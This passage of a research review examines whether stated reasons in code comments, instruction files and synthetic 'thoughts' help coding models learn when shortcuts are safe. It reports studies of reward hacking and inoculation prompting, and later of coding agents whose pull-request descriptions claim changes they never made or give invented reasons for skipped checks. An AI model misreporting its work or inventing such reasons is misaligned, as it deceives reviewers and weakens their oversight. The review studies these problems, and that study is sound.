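
Nearly all the behaviour in these experiments, such as writing a function that returns 2 for every number, is bad wherever it occurs, so the researchers could measure success by counting how often it appeared. Skipping validation is sometimes appropriate, so a count is not enough, as was also true in the experiments that deleted flawed code. A proper test would check whether models trained with true comments skip validation in more suitable places than models trained without them.

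Most of these experiments also fine-tune a finished model on a few thousand examples, whereas most of the human shortcuts a coding model learns from appear in pretraining. Riché and colleagues note that inoculation prompts have only a weak effect on base models, because these models don't reliably follow instructions, though the hard-coding experiment on Qwen-2-7B is a counterexample. They also cite a report by MacDiarmid and colleagues that inoculation prompting in production reinforcement learning cut the broad misbehaviour caused by reward hacking by 75% to 90%, but add that the prompt can encourage a model to explore more of the unwanted strategies.

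In most of the inoculation experiments, every flawed example had an explanation. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of imperfect labelling. Most of their training answers contained both a wanted and an unwanted trait, and 5% contained only the wanted one. They kept the inoculation prompt for the mixed answers, gave the clean ones a variety of ordinary prompts, and repeated the clean ones until they made up a quarter of the training. Across six experiments, this preserved more of the wanted trait than inoculating everything, and the unwanted trait appeared less often under ordinary prompts.

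They then introduced errors in each direction. When they put mixed answers under ordinary prompts, so that the unwanted trait appeared without an explanation, the models showed that trait substantially more often by default. Published code probably has this problem on a large scale. The result also fits the earlier calculation, in which explaining a few shortcuts barely changed the default habit.

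The opposite error, putting the inoculation prompt on clean answers, had little effect on how the model behaved without the prompt. It mainly weakened the behaviour when the prompt was present, roughly in proportion to the share of clean answers. If someone added comments about the gateway to functions that validate their input anyway, a model might learn to keep validating even where the comment is true, which would be a much safer mistake than leaving real shortcuts unexplained.

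## Whether putting reasons back improves the code that models write

If an explanation can change what a model learns from a shortcut, it makes sense to add explanations to code that lacks them. Programmers won't annotate millions of old files, so researchers have used language models to write the missing explanations, either for the training data or for a model to read while it works. Both approaches have raised scores on coding tests, but nearly all of these tests check only whether a program gives the right answers, so they don't measure whether it takes shortcuts in the right places.

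### Adding comments to training code

*Code Needs Comments* (Song, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt, made with models that are now far behind the best. The team started with the Python files used to train StarCoder, an open coding model. Comments made up about 22% of the non-space characters in those files. GPT-4 wrote comments for about 4,400 sample files in ten languages, and the team used these to train CodeLlama-7B to write comments. Models asked to comment a long file often dropped some of the code, so the team had CodeLlama write only the comments and copied every line of code from the original.

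They then trained copies of Llama 2 7B on different versions of the Python files and tested them on HumanEval and on MBPP, another set of short Python problems. The ten-attempt column gives the share of problems that a model solves at least once in ten tries.

| Training data | HumanEval, one attempt | HumanEval, ten attempts | MBPP, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 12.25% | 23.73% | 20.81% |
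| Files with comments removed | 16.46% | 34.22% | 19.00% |
| Files with original comments | 17.07% | 39.06% | 20.40% |
| Files with generated comments | 23.17% | 38.84% | 29.20% |

With generated comments, the model solved 38 of HumanEval's 164 problems (23.17%), compared with 27 (16.46%) with no comments. The programmers' own comments added only one solved problem to the 27. When the model had ten attempts at each problem, though, the original comments did as well as the generated ones. The generated comments may have made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, without helping it solve many new ones.

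The gains on a stronger model were also uneven. CodeLlama-7B scored 39.0% on HumanEval after training on files with comments it had written, compared with 33.5% after training on the same files with their original comments. But its MBPP score fell from 44.8% to 43.0%. A second round of commenting and training improved results only marginally.

Song and colleagues didn't sort the comments by what they explained. Most comments in the sample they print restate the next line, such as "import necessary libraries" above the import statements. Such comments could well help on HumanEval, where the model gets an English description and has to write the matching function. On the import script, such a comment would say that the program waits two seconds but leave out the supplier's bug, because the comment writer sees only the code.

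### Comments in training and in use

Comments could improve what a model learns in training or give it useful information when it works on code. To separate these effects, Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing*, trained models on code with and without comments, then tested each model on both kinds. In one of their examples, the line `return sorted(list)` is correct if capital letters should affect the order and a bug if they shouldn't, and a reader could learn which is intended only from a comment.

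Their data came from 116,372 Java methods, each in a buggy and a fixed version. Only about a fifth had developer comments, and many of those comments were poor, so the team removed them and had GPT-3.5 write five sentences for each method. These covered what the method does, why it exists, how it works, how to use it, and what must be true before or after it runs. The table shows the share of test methods for which a model's fix exactly matched the developers' fix.

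| Model and training | Tested without comments | Tested with comments |
|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+, trained without comments | 3.26% | 3.73% |
| CodeT5+, trained with comments | 2.78% | 9.80% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, trained without comments | 5.57% | 7.90% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, trained with comments | 5.09% | 12.77% |

The largest proportional gain was in a CodeT5+ model that had trained with comments. Adding comments at test time raised its score from 2.78% to 9.80%, compared with 3.26% for the model that never saw a comment. Comments at test time helped much more if the model had trained with them, but training with comments was slightly harmful if the test had none.

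The models learned to use comments, but did no better without them. In the earlier validation example, a written reason improves the default habit because a missing reason signals that a check is needed. The models couldn't learn a similar signal here because every method in the commented training set had comments.

The gain also depended on the comments containing information that the model lacked. GPT-3.5 wrote them from the fixed code, so they could reveal the fix. In one case, a method created a buffer but failed to store it, and GPT-3.5 wrote that the method ensures a buffer "is available for the specified grouping key". When the team tested the models with comments written from the buggy code instead, the benefit disappeared. The CodeT5+ model trained with comments made 2.67% of the fixes, slightly fewer than with no comments. A programmer's note about a gateway would also help by supplying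 information that the model lacks.

Vitale and colleagues analyzed which words influenced the fixes and found that both models relied most on the sentences about how the code works. When they retrained CodeT5+ without those sentences, it still made 91% more exact fixes than the model given no comments. But they didn't test the "why" sentences alone, and many of those sentences may have given little reason. One of the two examples they gave GPT-3.5 to imitate explains a method as "Generates code for this object."

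Two of their filters also removed the methods most like the import script. One dropped 20,123 examples with admitted technical debt, such as TODO comments. The other dropped 12,971 in which identical buggy code had different fixes or different buggy code had the same fix. A reason should matter most when identical code has different fixes, since the model has no other way to tell which fix is right.

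### Explaining what the code does or why

Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of comment directly in *Talking to Itself While Coding*. They had 14 models solve programming-competition problems from LiveCodeBench under different instructions about comments. The averages below are calculated from the results for each model. The last two columns show how many models had a score significantly different from their own score without any instruction.

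| Instruction about comments | Average share of problems solved | Models that did better | Models that did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 54.8% | | |
| Write none | 51.6% | 0 | 4 |
| Say what the code does | 54.2% | 2 | 3 |
| Say why each choice was made | 56.3% | 4 | 2 |
| Say both | 55.7% | 2 | 0 |

Models scored highest on average when they explained the reasons for their choices, and 10 of the 14 did better this way than when they described what the code does. But the advantage was small, and about two fifths of it came from one model, Llama-4-Maverick, which dropped from 45.3% to 32.6% when it had to describe its code. The effects also varied widely between models. GPT-OSS-120B improved from 69.1% to 75.4% when it explained its choices, while Grok-4.1-Fast fell from 85.1% to 81.0%.

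These "why" comments differ from the ones missing from the import script. A typical one explains that a lookup table avoids a slow nested loop. The model can work that out from the problem, so writing the comment serves as a reasoning step before the next line of code. Such reasoning could never reveal the contract's 50-item cap.

Pan and colleagues also took the block of comments that a stronger model had written above its own solution and placed it at the start of a weaker model's answer. When the stronger model's solution was correct, the comments raised the weaker model's pass rate by 17.2 percentage points on average. Comments from failed solutions had no reliable effect, though those problems were also harder.

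A cleaner comparison used the same problems but changed one step or the algorithm's name in each correct comment block. Qwen3-8B solved 53.6% of the problems without help, 70.8% with the correct comments and 48.2% with the altered ones. Rewording or shortening the correct comments did little harm as long as they kept the specific information.

The weaker models could not supply this information themselves. When the team asked four of them to write their own comments in various styles, only Qwen3-8B improved significantly, by 4.4 points, about a quarter of its gain from the stronger models' correct comments.

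The effect also appeared in a test on Java classes from real repositories, which are closer to ordinary programming than competition problems are. With correct comments, the weaker models solved 41 tasks they had failed without them, but failed 16 they had solved. The tests still checked only that the class compiled and worked, and none of the comments explained a deliberate shortcut.

### Reconstructing unwritten thinking

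A comment usually describes existing code. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) tried something more ambitious, reconstructing the thinking that led a writer from one passage to the next. They treated a published text as the compressed result of a longer thought process. They split web pages about mathematics into passages of about eight sentences, then had GPT-4o-mini read each passage along with the text before it and write down the background knowledge and reasoning that the author had left out.

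They then continued training TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on the pages and the added thoughts. Half the time, the thought came before its passage, so the model learned to predict the passage from the thought. The other half, the thought came after, so the model learned to infer the thought from the passage.

The trained model solved 25.4% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition problems. A model trained repeatedly on the original pages solved 5.7%, and one trained on the same total amount of fresh text solved 11.2%. A model trained on paraphrases with reasoning written into them solved 19.4%, so some of the benefit came simply from training on more reasoning.

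Scores were also higher when each thought stayed beside the passage it explained. When the team mixed the thoughts in as ordinary text, without this pairing, the score on MATH fell to 22.4%, and the score on easier word problems fell from 33.6% to 20.2%. This suggests that an explanation of a shortcut in code may be more useful next to the shortcut than in a separate document, although the experiment used no code for training or testing.

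Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) use a simpler procedure in *Thinking Augmented Pre-Training*. They ask an open model to simulate the thoughts of an expert reading a document, then add those thoughts to the end of the document. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, one on plain documents and the other on documents with thoughts. The second model solved 50.1% of school-level word problems, compared with 19.2% for the first, although it was trained on only about a third as many documents.

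The documents were educational web pages and mathematics, with no separate collection of code, but some of the tests involved programming. After 100 billion tokens of this training and some fine-tuning, Llama 3.2 3B scored 65.2% on HumanEval, compared with 45.7% after fine-tuning alone. Qwen2.5-7B scored 89.0%, compared with 81.7%. Some of the gain may come from the extra training rather than the thoughts. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen2.5-7B stayed at 39%.

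Because the thoughts come after the document, they can't help the model predict that document, but they give it practice in analysing what it has just read. In a code corpus, the same method might teach a model to look for the reason behind a strange two-second sleep, but wouldn't directly teach it when to write one.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, lengthen documents by inserting explanations at up to 32 points in each. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct writes each explanation after seeing the text before and after it. The team trained small, 300-million-parameter models on 164,000 web documents expanded this way. They estimate that a model trained without the explanations would need 1.8 times as many real documents to predict new web text equally well. For plain rephrasing of the documents, the factor was 1.48.

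They also measured how well their models predicted Python files from GitHub. The best version with long documents had an average error 0.24 lower than the version with plain rephrasing, even though the training text was general web pages. So the benefit can carry over to code. But better prediction of published code may just mean that the model reproduces programmers' average habits more accurately, including how often they skip checks.

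### Labelling code instead of explaining it

It takes less work to tell a model which code is good without saying why. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. An automatic scorer rated pieces of the training text, and the team put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each. After training, they started every prompt with the "good" marker. One of their three tasks was to write Python code that follows the language's style guide. Across the three tasks, the markers reduced unwanted output by up to a factor of ten, and the models kept their ability on other tasks.

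Labelling flawed functions instead of deleting them lets a model learn from whatever is useful in them. Labels suit style-guide rules because those rules apply almost everywhere. But whether a shortcut is good depends on the situation, which a label doesn't describe.

If an expert reviewer who knows every project in the validation example marks as bad only the 7 functions that skip validation on user input, 93 good functions remain. Of these, 27 skip validation, so a model asked for good code skips it 29% of the time. The model still can't tell the two groups apart, so it leaves about 20 of the 70 public functions unchecked, compared with 24 before labelling. If a static analyser instead marks all 34 skips as bad, the model always validates, as it would if the skips had been deleted.

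Perfect labels therefore remove little of the problem, and cruder labels remove the good shortcuts along with the bad. A true comment about the gateway would work better than either kind of label, because it distinguishes good shortcuts from bad ones.

### Instruction files for coding agents

Developers can also give a coding agent their reasons when it needs them. Many repositories now contain an instruction file, often called AGENTS.md, which the agent reads before it starts. In the shop's file, a developer might write that the gateway has already rejected malformed rows, so the import parser needs no checks. That one sentence could cover every function behind the gateway, and it would come from someone who knows the gateway exists.

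The results so far are mixed. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) found that instruction files such as AGENTS.md tended to reduce the share of tasks that agents completed and raised the cost by more than 20%. The agents generally followed the instructions, which led them to explore and test more, and unnecessary requirements made the tasks harder. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding Agents* (Lulla, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) reported that agents with a file ran faster and produced fewer output tokens, with a similar completion rate.

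Both teams compared having a file with having none, so their results don't isolate the effect of reasons from that of commands, descriptions of the repository and general advice. A long file of rules could easily slow an agent down even if one sentence in it prevented a bad mistake. A fairer test would give agents the same rule with and without its reason, then set tasks where following the rule would be wrong. For example, the file could say not to add checks to the parser, and the task could be to reuse the parser behind a public web form. An agent that knew the reason for the rule would have grounds to add the checks anyway.

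The bug-fixing results suggest that training affects how much an agent gains from such a file. Adding comments at test time raised CodeT5+'s score by about half a percentage point if it had trained without comments and by 7 points if it had trained with them. Modern agents follow text far better than that small model, but a model that has seen many shortcuts beside their true reasons may still make better use of a new reason than one that has seen only the code.

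An instruction file can also become outdated. If the shop later removes its gateway but leaves the sentence in the file, the agent will have a written reason to skip checks that the parser now needs.

### When the reason is a guess

The main objection to adding reasons afterwards is that a model may invent them. A false reason could be worse than none, because it makes a careless shortcut look deliberate. Song and colleagues give an example, though they include it to show a different fault, explaining a program instead of adding comments to it. The program hands out sweets to prisoners sitting in a circle, and its author had written "this is too slow" above the main function. The model turned the sweets into executions and wrote that the code was slow because it ignored the circle. The code actually handles the circle correctly, but it is slow because it hands out the sweets one at a time,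 when a single division would give the answer.

A better model would get that one right, because the true reason is visible in the code. It could not do the same for a missing check whose explanation is a gateway in another system. It could only choose a likely explanation, and careful selection among several guesses wouldn't solve this. In one version of their method, Ruan and colleagues have a model write several possible thoughts *Z* for a passage *X* and pick one at random, with each thought weighted by

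w = p(Z, X) / q(Z | X)

The numerator is the probability that the model gives to the thought and the passage together. The denominator is the probability that the model writes that thought after reading the passage. The weight favours plausible thoughts that make the passage easier to predict, and it corrects for thoughts that the model produces too readily. Training on the chosen thoughts improved the model over at least three rounds, but the formula does not measure whether a thought is true of the particular case.

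In the validation example, 27 of the 34 missing checks are safe because of a gateway. Suppose the model has learned only this proportion. With enough guesses to choose from, the method would attach the gateway explanation to about 27 of the 34 functions, but about 6 of those explanations would be false, and about 6 functions that are behind a gateway would get some other explanation. The annotations would repeat the fault they were meant to correct, because they would match the overall rate but put some explanations on the wrong functions.

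Training on false reasons does not always give a model bad habits. Suppose an annotator writes "input already checked upstream" above all 34 functions that skip validation, including 7 where the comment is false. A model trained on them learns to skip validation after that comment and to validate without it, which is a sound rule even though some of the examples are wrong. As with inoculation prompting, the comment explains the missing check whether or not it is true. If a programmer who knows whether the input has been checked then writes the comments, the model will validate when it should.

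Letting the model write the comment as well as the code is dangerous because most of its claims about upstream checks would be false. A reviewer who might have questioned an unexplained missing check would find a confident explanation beside it. An invented reason can also be too vague to teach a model anything. "Kept simple for readability" fits any function that lacks a check, so a model that learns to skip validation after those words hasn't learned when skipping it is safe.

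Models tend to follow wrong comments. When Pan and colleagues put comments about a different problem above the weaker models' answers, pass rates fell by 20.8 points on average, compared with 17.9 points for random text of the same length. Vitale and colleagues found a bug where part of a generated comment seemed to mislead the model, which wrote the correct fix once they deleted that part. Neither experiment used a false excuse for a shortcut, but models probably wouldn't ignore one.

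In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) estimated how often agents misdescribe their own work, using 23,247 pull requests by five agents. Their scoring method flagged 1.7% of the pull requests for signs of a mismatch, such as a description that mentions tests when no test file changed. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. In a sample that the researchers checked by hand, 74% of the flags were right, but the method missed 45% of the clear mismatches.

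The team also sorted 432 partial or complete mismatches by type, and in 45.4% of them the description claimed a change that the agent had not made. Some of these were probably unfinished work, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty changes and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests, compared with 80.0% of the others. Many of the misleading descriptions therefore never entered a project's main code, but they can still enter a training set that includes rejected pull requests.

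The low rate of 1.7% applies only to claims about what changed, which a reader can check against the code. For example, a reviewer can see whether an agent added the validation step it described. But if the agent writes that validation is unnecessary because a gateway has already checked the input, the reviewer can't tell from the change alone whether that is true. False reasons could therefore be more common than false descriptions, and fewer reviewers would notice them.

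Agents compare well with people at describing individual changes. In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, Pham and Ghaleb (2026) gave agents' commit messages a median score of 0.72 for how closely they matched the code, compared with 0.68 for people's. They also scored how closely pull request descriptions matched the commit messages, and people scored slightly higher, at 0.88 compared with 0.86 for agents.

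However, the commit score may undervalue reasons. Pham and Ghaleb had another model write a message from the changed lines alone, then measured how similar the real message was. "Wait two seconds before reading the export" would probably match such a message closely. "The supplier's API reports the export as ready too early" would match less well, though it is more useful to anyone deciding whether to copy the wait. Agents could score higher than people partly because more of what they write describes the change rather than explaining it.

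The annotating model would guess less if it had the records in which people explained their choices. Given the issue about bug 812, the model could copy the reason for the sleep into a comment and cite the bug number, so that an agent could later check whether the supplier had fixed the bug. This would work only where somebody had written the reason down, and in the five Java projects described earlier, nearly half the changes had no stated need. For changes like those, the model would have to write that the reason is unknown to avoid guessing.
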